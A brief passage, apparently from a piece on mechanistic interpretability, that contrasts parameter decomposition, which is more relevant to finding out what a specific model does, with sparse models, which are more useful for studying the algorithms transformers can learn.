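Parameter decomposition is therefore more relevant for finding out what a particular model does, even though the circuits it finds are harder to read. Sparse models are more useful for studying what kinds of algorithm a transformer can learn, and those algorithms may suggest what to look for in dense models.
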